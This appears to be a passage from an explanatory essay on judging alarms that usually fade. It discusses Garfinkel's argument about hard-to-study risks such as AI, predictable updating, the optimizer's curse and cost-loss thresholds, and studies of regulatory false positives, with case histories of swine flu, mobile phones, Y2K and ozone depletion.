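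Together, the premises imply that people come to worry less about well-studied risks but keep worrying about the others. Garfinkel thinks this may largely explain why people concerned with existential risk worry so much about AI. He does not call them irrational, even if better-informed observers will later think they worried too much.

He illustrates the point with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and a player initially gives each a 10 percent chance of paying. The player cannot see the payouts, but the first machine has a model number and its manufacturer will answer questions about it. The second has no markings. Most likely, the player soon learns that the first machine never pays and still gives the second a 10 percent chance, so the second is the better choice.

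A commenter on Garfinkel's post objected that with enough machines, the player should eventually find one that certainly pays and forget about the unmarked one. Garfinkel agreed that the story works only if the list is short, and suggested nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. If five of these six risks were easy to study and independent, and each had a 90 percent chance of proving minor, the chance that all five would prove minor would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With twenty such risks, the chance would be about 12 percent.

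### Is 10 percent too high?

Another commenter thought so. Many things could provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat", and this commenter expected about 99 percent of them to look implausible later. Suppose that credence in those falls to 1 percent and that the remaining 1 percent of threats turn out to be certain doom. The starting credence can then be at most

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02,

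or about 2 percent. The commenter added that the continued worry of many people who had thought hard about a risk could easily justify 10 percent.

Garfinkel replied that he meant the figure only for the most plausible risks. For most suggested risks, such as human extinction following a collapse of honeybees, he would start below 1 percent. This answers the objection, but it makes the first premise harder to apply, because someone has to decide which alarms are among the most plausible before studying them closely.

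The commenter's sum is useful beyond this dispute because it shows how the fade rate limits the starting credence. If 90 percent of alarms will fade to a credence of 1 percent, the starting credence cannot exceed 10.9 percent. Anyone who says that nearly all alarms of some kind fade to nearly nothing is therefore committed to a low credence in the next one.

Another objection is that some evidence is available even when the details are obscure. One commenter argued that the expected power of a technology alone can justify serious worry, and thought that 50 percent might be a reasonable starting point for AI more capable than people. Garfinkel acknowledges that the starting point matters a great deal for hard-to-study risks and that nobody knows how to choose it. His argument is also little use to someone who considers the existing case for disaster nearly decisive.

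### Foreseeable changes of mind

A planner can rationally keep a credence of 10 percent while thinking it will probably fall. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, an essay that partly inspired Garfinkel's. A rational credence has to equal the average of the credences the planner might hold later, each weighted by its probability, but it does not have to be equally likely to rise and fall.

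Suppose study has a 90 percent chance of lowering the credence to 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 91 percent. The average is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10.

The planner should expect to become less worried after the study but should still say 10 percent today, because a small chance of a large rise balances the likely fall. A ticket that pays $100 if the danger is real would sell for $10 today. Someone who sold it and bought it back after the study would make $9 nine times in ten, when the price had fallen to $1, and lose $81 the other time, when it had risen to $91. The average profit would be zero.

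Lopsided updates are common. If an event could happen on any day before a deadline, its probability should drop a little each day it doesn't happen and jump if it does. Lewis also uses a January 2022 forecast that gave Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of re-election. Good news might raise it to 63 percent, and bad news might lower it to 54. These changes average out to zero only if good news is twice as likely as bad, which makes sense if Macron is the favourite.

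The averaging rule also shows a mistake in how people use the claim that most alarms fade. In the slot-machine story, the 10 percent credence already implies the 90 percent chance of fading. A planner who starts at 10 percent and then lowers it because such alarms usually fade has counted the same fact twice. Lowering it is justified only if the original figure ignored the record of similar alarms.

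People who make this mistake may look like good forecasters for years. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus correctly gives 90 percent, while one forecaster says 99 percent. Opinion moves towards the forecaster nine times out of ten. But the forecaster's Brier score, an average of squared errors in which lower is better, is 0.196, compared with 0.180 for the consensus. The arithmetic is the same for a sceptic who gives each of ten alarms a 1 percent chance when the correct figure is 10 percent.

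### When people should expect to worry more

Estimates of a risk can also rise with more evidence. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, Joe Carlsmith describes a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill them. They therefore put their chance of dying at 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They will most likely pass that point without seeing a sign, and their estimate will rise to 10 percent, even though they will probably survive.

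Carlsmith thinks that some moderate views about AI have this structure. A person may expect very capable AI within decades, give it a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and doubt that anyone can measure that chance beforehand. Such a person should expect to become more worried as the technology arrives, and less worried later if it proves safe. This pattern depends on the order of the evidence. If the passengers could hear early how big the waterfall was, their worry would more likely fall from the start. This is compatible with Garfinkel's argument about full clarity, because the passengers would also be reassured in most cases if they could see the whole river.

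Someone worried about an outcome should never give more than a 1/x chance to their credence in it growing x-fold, so the chance that it will double can be at most 50 percent and the chance of a tenfold rise at most 10 percent. Otherwise, the cases in which it rose would be enough to push their average future credence above today's figure. In the boat example, the rise from 8 to 10 percent is a factor of 1.25, so its 80 percent probability is exactly the maximum.

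Carlsmith found that he had violated this constraint himself. In an earlier report, he had estimated a 65 percent chance that people would build the relevant systems by 2070 and a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by then. Together, these estimates implied a risk of about 8 percent once such systems existed. When he imagined facing one, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant, so he concluded that 5 percent was too low.

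Carlsmith blames a failure of imagination, like that of recruits who know that war is terrible and are still shocked by the trenches. This explanation depends on trusting the later reaction. He notes that someone with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of the risk of a crash just because they expect to panic on the plane. He generally trusts his future self about AI, who will have more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who is 99.99 percent confident should think there is less than a 1 percent chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99 percent.

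### The most alarming estimate on a list

So far, the 10 percent has been a credence based on everything the person knows. Many published risk figures are rougher, and people tend to notice the highest ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the highest of several uncertain estimates will usually be too high, even if each estimate is right on average, because an upward error makes an estimate more likely to rank first.

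Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which three options all have a true value of zero and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, and with thirty options it averages about 2. This overestimate is smaller when the true values differ a lot, because errors then have less influence on which option ranks first. In 2007, Smith and Winkler published a correction for an error in the simulation behind some of their figures, but that pattern still held.

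The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how the true values vary before anyone has looked at this particular case. If both the prior and the errors follow normal curves, the corrected value is

m + (e − m) × v / (v + w),

where

- m is the mean of the prior;
- e is the estimate;
- v is the variance of the prior, a measure of how widely the true values spread;
- w is the variance of the error in the estimate.

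With m = 0 and v = w, an estimate of 3 falls to 1.5 and an estimate of −3 rises to −1.5. The correction therefore raises very low estimates as much as it lowers very high ones.

Suppose that a type of hazard typically has a probability near one in 100,000, and count each factor of ten above or below that as one unit. A reported risk of one in 100 is then an estimate of 3, which the correction lowers to a midpoint of about one in 3,000. A reported risk of one in 100 million is an estimate of −3, which the correction raises to a midpoint of about one in 3 million. A planner who chooses the design with the lowest estimated risk out of thirty should therefore expect it to be more dangerous than estimated.

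*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the same effect, stresses that the curse inflates the estimate but doesn't necessarily make the choice wrong. Correcting the estimates can change their order only if some are noisier than others. With m = 0 and v = 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 becomes 1.5, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 1.6. A well-studied hazard could come to rank above a speculative one in the same way.

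This seems to contradict Garfinkel, who says that people should worry more about the speculative hazard. The disagreement is about what the initial number represents. If 10 percent is a first impression, the planner should correct it, and correct it more for subjects where impressions are unreliable. If the 10 percent already includes that correction, Garfinkel's argument applies and the planner should not lower it further. One reader of Muehlhauser's post found it unclear which prior to use, and nobody has a good answer for unprecedented dangers.

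In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried to estimate how large the bias could be by simulating a researcher who ranks 100 threats by their probability of causing extinction. The true probabilities followed a power law that started at one in 10 million, with tenfold higher probabilities being ten times rarer. The researcher's estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68 percent of the time, a spread based loosely on surveys of experts. In the median run, the top estimate was too high by a factor of 60,000.

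titotal describes the model as flawed and the inputs as very uncertain, and still thinks that people should work on preventing these threats. Several features of the model make the headline figure look worse than it is for a planner. With those inputs, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1 percent, so a list of 100 will almost never contain one. The researcher also makes a single estimate of each threat and never revises it in light of evidence.

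The factor of 60,000 is also a median. Under titotal's assumptions, a threat that the researcher puts at 1 percent has a median true probability of less than one in a million. But expected loss depends on the mean, which is higher, at roughly one in 85,000, because a few of those threats are far more likely than the rest. The researcher's estimate is still about 850 times too high, so the curse could be severe if errors are really this large, though much less severe than with a factor of 60,000.

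### When a fading alarm is worth acting on

Suppose an alarm has survived these corrections and the planner still expects it to fade. Acting costs C, which includes any benefits given up, and would prevent a loss L if the danger is real. On average, action pays when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

If precautions cost $5 million (C) and would prevent a $100 million loss (L), the threshold for acting is 5 percent. A planner whose credence in the loss (p) is 10 percent should therefore act, even though nine in ten such alarms will be false. Acting on ten of them would cost $50 million and prevent an average of $100 million in losses. If precautions cost $20 million each time, the threshold would be 20 percent and the planner should accept the risk. The fade rate affects the decision only through p, since it provides no information about C or L.

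*Rock is Strong*, a reply by Zvi Mowshowitz to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses a guard at a pillow shop who checks every noise and always finds that it was the wind. If he simply assumed it was the wind, he would almost always be right. But whether he should keep checking also depends on the cost of a check and the loss it could prevent, which his record of correct guesses doesn't include. Suppose he hears one noise a night, a robbery happens once in fifteen years, and a check costs 50 cents of his time and would prevent a $5,000 theft. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a robber is above one in 10,000. The chance on any given night is about one in 5,500, so he should check. If the theft would cost only $2,000, the threshold would be one in 4,000, and he should not.

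The fade rate gives a better argument for studying a danger first. Take the $5 million precaution again, and suppose that research would move the credence from 10 percent to either 1 or 91 percent, with the probabilities in Lewis's kind of sum. Acting at once is worth $5 million on average. Waiting for the result and acting only on bad news is worth

0.1 × (0.91 × 100 − 5) = $8.6 million,

so the planner could pay up to $3.6 million for the research. This assumes that waiting does no harm. If delay makes the precaution less effective, waiting remains the better choice as long as the precaution can still prevent about $60 million of the $100 million loss. For Garfinkel's hardest cases the research may never produce a clear answer, and then waiting gains nothing.

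As with the colliders, when L is enormous, the decision can depend on a tiny p that nobody can judge reliably. The rule also treats each alarm separately, but a government facing twenty alarms may not be able to afford every precaution that passes the test.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

People sometimes dismiss an alarm by saying that nobody can know what will happen, rather than by claiming that the alarm will fade, and then behave as if the outcome will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy and accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it about AI. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that every imagined future for AI is a "distant possibility", and that society should go ahead with it.

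Alexander looks for a better argument behind this and considers three. The first is that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. He replies that the rate depends on which cases one counts. A hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. The second argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander imagines a giant alien starship approaching the Earth and points out that listing more harmless reasons for its visit does not make it safer. The third is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he says, doctors treated a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as evidence that the virus did not spread that way.

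These replies refute the claim that ignorance implies safety. Alexander goes further, saying that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 percent, but this rule has the same defect as counting scenarios. The aliens might attack, trade or fly past, and a person who knows nothing about them cannot give each of those 50 percent, so ignorance alone does not justify a high probability either.

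Cowen also argued, in a passage Alexander quotes but does not answer, that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together, so people who reason at length about the future may talk themselves into pessimism. If so, their estimates of the chance of disaster are biased upwards and a planner should lower them, though Cowen does not indicate how far. His examples of fire and printing fit the cost-loss rule better than a claim about probability, because they suggest that C, the benefit lost by holding back, can be very large. Someone could therefore accept a real chance of disaster and still favour going ahead, but would have to give at least rough values for p and L.

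### Failed predictions of doom

A long list of failed prophecies can also seem to justify ignoring the next one. Garfinkel's slides for *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI* open with a failed forecast that Bertrand Russell published in 1951. Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government.

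The more confident a warning was, the more its failure should count against the theory behind it. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander considers warnings that sending a new type of weapon to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Suppose one theory gives each new weapon a 2 percent chance of doing so, another gives it no chance, and a person starts with even odds between them. After three new weapons and no nuclear attack, the first theory still has a probability of 48.5 percent. If the first theory had instead put the chance at 50 percent each time, its probability would have fallen to 11 percent. A long record counts against even the 2 percent theory, whose probability would fall to about 27 percent after fifty new weapons and no nuclear attack.

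*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, argues that survivors can take no comfort from a record of failed predictions of extinction, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to count it. The same observer selection effect complicates the appeal to the Earth's long survival. The post calls it "anthropic shadow", a term taken from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom.

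One commenter answered that frequent extinction-level disasters should have left traces of near misses, and that scientists know of few or none. Another questioned the logic by imagining someone who flips a biased coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, may paint a blue tile red. People who end up with a blue tile will have seen fewer heads, on average, than the coin's bias would suggest. Yet anyone who has the full record of flips should estimate the bias by counting heads, because the colour of the tile adds no information. By the same reasoning, once people know which catastrophes have occurred, their own survival should not change their estimate of the rate.

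The post's author replied that a person can see a red tile but cannot observe their own extinction. The relevance of this difference depends on whether one's own existence counts as evidence or only as a condition for having any, and the exchange ended without agreement.

Even if the author is right, the argument defends only predictions of events that would have left no witnesses. Two of Russell's three outcomes would have left many witnesses, as would the mass famines that readers of *The Population Bomb* feared.

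## Counts of false alarms and missed warnings

Measuring how often alarms prove false requires a list of past alarms chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a judgment of whether each was false. Most of the commonly cited lists fail the first condition. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, contains 14 case studies, including asbestos and PCBs. All are false negatives, meaning real harms that nobody acted on in time despite warnings. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

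The second volume, published in 2013, was meant to fill that gap. Its chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, examines 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation. The chapter builds on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

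### Eighty-eight alleged false positives

The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. More than half of the cases came from four publications about exaggerated scares.

Their definition of a regulatory false positive has two parts. First, an authority must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count, but a decision to do more research does not. Second, later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The term comes from a scale used in climate assessments, where high confidence starts at 67 percent. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and used individual journal articles only when there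 was no review.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard exists and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No authority acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power |
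| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Fighting one risk could create another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Both parts of the definition hold | Saccharin |

Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage but acid had harmed sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore counted acid rain as a real risk, although the critics were right about most forests.

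Nitrites stop the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators decided against a ban, and in 1978 they told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. By the late 1990s cured meat contained about a fifth as much nitrite as it had twenty years earlier, with no loss of protection against botulism. One of the four publications had listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares, but Hansen and Tickner see the episode as sensible risk management.

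### Swine flu and the other three

The most costly of the four false positives began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza. One died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains typically caused a few cases late in one flu season and an epidemic in the next, and every new strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic.

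David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended making enough vaccine for the whole country, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of $3.9 billion, spending $135 million on it would have been worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the threshold would have been about 7 percent.

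One of the CDC's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer. Some experts later said that Sencer and a few others discussed this only during a break in the meeting, and rejected it because distribution would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before massive outbreaks began. Meanwhile, a British experiment and an American study in monkeys suggested that the virus was mild. The British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms.

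About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine before the CDC suspended the programme in December. By the middle of that month, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

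The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. They probably cost about as much as the federal programme, including $83 million in compensation plus legal and administrative costs.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight. They have a good case for making the vaccine, since the stakes were high and the cost was small by comparison. Their case for injecting it at once is weaker, because the injections caused the deaths. Storing the vaccine would have avoided those deaths, but it would also have slowed the response if the pandemic had come.

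The other three false positives did less harm. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but later research indicated that the mechanism behind these cancers does not operate in people. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s. The World Health Organization (WHO) concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner count irradiation as a false positive only for consumers, because they found no equally strong evidence that it is safe for workers.

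The last case was Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the disease to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than in 1970, probably because of the weather. The blight and swine flu were natural hazards, so only saccharin and food irradiation were false positives about a technology.

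### Why 4 in 88 is not the rate of false alarms

About 4.5 percent of the 88 cases picked by critics of regulation met this definition. That would be the rate of false alarms only if the 88 cases were a representative sample of all alarms. But a list of alleged mistakes was unlikely to include warnings that everyone came to accept, or foolish warnings that everyone soon forgot.

The definition also excludes false alarms on which no authority acted, though these can do serious damage. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues reported on 12 children with bowel problems and autism, and suggested a link with the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner classify the scare as an unregulated alarm because health authorities kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. In 2012 and 2013 doctors around Swansea, in Wales,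 reported more than 1,000 suspected measles cases, many of them in children who had missed the vaccine during the scare.

If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and an authority had acted on each, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the list. If the 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share of false alarms would be 53 percent. These assumptions are extreme, but they show that the true share could be far higher than 4.5 percent.

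The classification of the 28 risks as real is also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the 2007 article counted some uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The researchers sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and sometimes took a statistical association as proof of cause. Cox argues that such criteria could class even nonexistent risks as real, which might explain why so few false positives turned up. The National Academies raise a related objection to this kind of analysis in general, which is that real decisions seldom divide neatly into danger and no danger. Whether acid rain was a danger, for example, depended on which forests one meant.

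Even a perfect count of regulatory false positives would not show how often alarms are false, because the count also depends on how much evidence regulators demand before acting. Suppose two regulators face the same 100 alarms, of which 20 are real dangers and 80 are false. A strict regulator acts on ten alarms, nine of them real, which gives one false positive and 11 false negatives. A more cautious regulator acts on 50 alarms, 18 of them real, which gives 32 false positives and two false negatives.

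Hansen and Tickner suggest that slow procedures, court review and cost-benefit tests keep false positives rare. If so, regulators who relaxed those requirements should expect more false positives. Hansen and Tickner therefore go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced as an argument against precaution. More false positives might still be acceptable, but that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

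### Mobile phones since 2013

Much more evidence now exists on some of the unsettled cases, including mobile phones. In 2011 the WHO's cancer research agency classified radiation from phones as a possible cause of cancer. According to *International and National Expert Group Evaluations*, studies of people showed no overall increase in glioma or meningioma, two kinds of brain tumour, but a higher risk of glioma among the heaviest users.

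Karipidis (2024), a review commissioned by the WHO, combined evidence from 63 articles. It estimated that phone users had 1.01 times the glioma risk of people who did not use phones regularly, with a 95 percent range of 0.89 to 1.13. Risk did not rise with years of use or total calling time. A second review found no link with several other cancers, including leukaemia and thyroid cancer, according to *New study adds to evidence* (2025), an announcement by Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA. The same ARPANSA scientist led both reviews.

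The first review's confidence rating of "moderate" does not mean less than 67 percent, although it sounds too low for Hansen and Tickner's test. The grades have no fixed percentages. Only questions with randomised trials can receive the higher grade, as a co-author explains in Science Media Centre's *Mobile phones not linked to brain cancers, WHO-commissioned review finds*.

In 2018 an American government study reported tumours in rats exposed to mobile phone radiation. To Vima's *Αθώα τα κινητά, δεν προκαλούν καρκίνο* (2026) describes a joint Korean and Japanese experiment that exposed rats throughout their lives and found no significant increase in tumours. The new experiment does not rule out an effect at the higher American dose, because it used 4 watts per kilogram of body weight and the American study used up to 6.

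Some critics remain unconvinced. Microwave News points out in *Decoding New WHO–ICNIRP Cancer Review* (2024) that many of the reviewers have close ties to ICNIRP, the commission that publishes international exposure guidelines. According to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, a companion review on chemical stress in cells excluded about 99.5 percent of the relevant studies. The US health department opened its own inquiry in September 2026, though IFLScience doubts that it will add much in *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026).

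These objections do not outweigh the evidence on brain tumours, which probably now meets the 67 percent test. If so, phones would leave the unsettled category, but they would become a fifth false positive only if an authority had acted on the fear, and advice to be careful does not count as acting. In 2010 France banned advertising that promotes phones to children under 14, so there is a case for counting phones as a false positive there. Elsewhere they would mostly join the unregulated alarms, which do not add to the study's count of false positives even when the fear fades.

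### Mazur's thirty-one warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a better list in his 2004 book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. In the 1970s, a team led by Edward Lawless had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. The team chose 45 to study in detail, intending them to be representative but following no strict criteria. Mazur took 31 of these, dating from 1948 to 1971, and judged each warning with 30 to 50 years of hindsight.

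Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that he found 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, so 42 percent were false. With only 31 cases, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly lie between about 26 and 59 percent, even if the cases were a random sample.

Lawless's team chose its cases before many of their outcomes were clear, which makes Mazur's figure more informative than 4 in 88. But his figure covers only alarms that became public controversies. A warning also counts as "true" if the threat to health was real, even if it was much smaller than people feared. The figure is therefore little help in judging Garfinkel's starting credence of 10 percent, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

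Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. The source was the clearest sign, as warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be true.

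These signs can mislead. Rachel Carson's warning that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife was sound, even though she wrote as a journalist and citizen and her readers already had other health scares in mind. The saccharin alarm came from laboratory research but was false. Mazur also drew the signs from the 31 cases they describe, so they need testing on other alarms.

Some of Mazur's cases also appear in Hansen and Tickner's table, which cites his book for seven alleged false positives. Hansen and Tickner accepted none of the seven. For example, Mazur judged the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, while they left it unsettled. Of the others, they classed mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate as real risks and laundry detergents as an unregulated alarm. They and Mazur disagree partly about the evidence and partly because he asked whether a warning was true, while they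 asked whether a government had acted on a danger that did not exist.

### How the choice of cases shapes the answer

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they counted the two differently. They identified false positives by applying a strict test to a list compiled by critics, and took false negatives from case studies that the agency had selected because warnings had gone unheeded. Both volumes show that ignoring warnings can do great harm, but not which error is more common.

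The sceptics have the same problem in reverse. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined a series of environmental and health scares in *But Is It True?* (1995) and found most of them weakly supported. Hansen and Tickner cite him in their table for seven cases, including acid rain and global warming, and class five as real risks. Wildavsky wanted good evidence of harm before the government acted, so he counted uncertainty against the alarm. Hansen and Tickner counted it against the critics, because they wanted good evidence of safety before they called a regulation mistaken.

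In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), the science journalist Ronald Bailey (not the Bailey who studied measurement errors) cites more dramatic failed predictions. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution forecast in 1970 that 75 percent of living animal species would be extinct before 2000. Bailey infers that people should be sceptical of fears about AI.

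All of Bailey's examples are failed predictions, and all the cases in the first *Late Lessons* volume are harms, so neither list can be used to estimate an error rate. As with the warnings about Ukraine, a failed prediction also counts for less if it was made without confidence. Bailey quotes Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds against humanity surviving the century at three to one, which left a one in four chance of survival.

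### The year-2000 bug and averted harm

A precaution that works can make the warning look false. In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could process 2000 as 1900. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. When 2000 came, there were few serious failures, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

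The year 2000 computer bug caused real failures. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued over tills that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. After the new year, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers repaired many similar faults, but it is still unclear how much damage those faults would have done if organisations had waited and fixed whatever broke.

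The best evidence on whether the Y2K repairs were needed comes from places that prepared less. Italy started late and had few serious failures, and so did many small businesses that had done little. The economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary. But those who prepared less still benefited from other people's work, because software companies sold the same corrected programs everywhere and late starters could copy solutions that others had paid for. Some also relied less on computers. The comparison is evidence against predictions of general collapse, and probably against the need for some of the more expensive checks, but it cannot show that the repairs were worthless.

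Swine flu is easier to judge than acid rain. The virus did not return even in countries with no mass vaccination, so the American programme cannot explain its absence. The 1996 federal report on acid rain warned that damage might spread to more forests unless pollution fell, and the United States then cut the pollution. Healthy forests today are what one would expect whether the warning was exaggerated or the controls worked.

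To tell a false alarm from a disaster that was prevented, researchers can sometimes look at places that took no action, or at faults that engineers found and repaired. For a danger that threatens the whole world at once, there may be no place that took no action to use as a comparison.

People who worry about AI have asked for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. It would record whether the people building the technology shared the fear, and whether the argument could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Nobody appears to have published one. Lawless's collection of more than 200 episodes may be the nearest substitute, though it stops in the 1970s and mostly concerns smaller dangers. To be useful, a new dataset would also have to record how people responded to each warning. Otherwise it would count some warnings that led to successful precautions as false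 alarms.

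## Four technological alarms followed over decades

Mazur judged each of the 31 warnings once, decades later. In the intervening years, estimates of a danger can rise and fall several times, and people have to act on the estimate they have at the time. Concerns about ozone loss, genetically altered bacteria, nuclear winter and self-replicating nanomachines have all lasted long enough to show how this happens.

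### Ozone loss

A layer of ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The first alarm about this layer concerned supersonic airliners. In 1971 the *New York Times* obtained a draft article by the chemist Harold Johnston, who argued that a fleet of these airliners would destroy enough ozone to cause blindness. That year Congress ended the American supersonic airliner project, after a campaign that had also objected to the planes' noise.

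In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times.

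Forecasts of the eventual damage changed repeatedly, largely because laboratories kept revising the speeds of the reactions involved.

| Source and year | Forecast of global ozone loss |
|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | 7.5% |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 16.5% |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1984 | 2 to 4% |
| NASA, January 1986 | 5 to 8% by 2100 |

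Losing even a few percent of the ozone would have mattered, because the 1982 report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1 percent lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). But few people had much trust in the forecasts. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that a British government study considered such estimates of doubtful significance.

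The United States acted early on part of the problem. In 1975, a federal task force recommended banning CFCs in most spray cans unless new evidence cleared them. The Academy's 1976 report supported the theory but advised postponing regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The ban took effect in 1978 but did not cover refrigerators, for which industry said substitutes would be harder to find.

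Concern then faded. *NASA and the Environment* (Lambright, 2005) describes how the satellite researcher Donald Heath told the Environmental Protection Agency in 1981 that he could see a 1 percent global loss of ozone. The agency called his evidence "mildly suggestive", and he let the matter drop. Robert Watson, who ran NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, believed the threat was real, but in 1984 he sided with industry in asking for more research before any further bans. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 recognised the problem internationally but did not require any country to cut CFC production.

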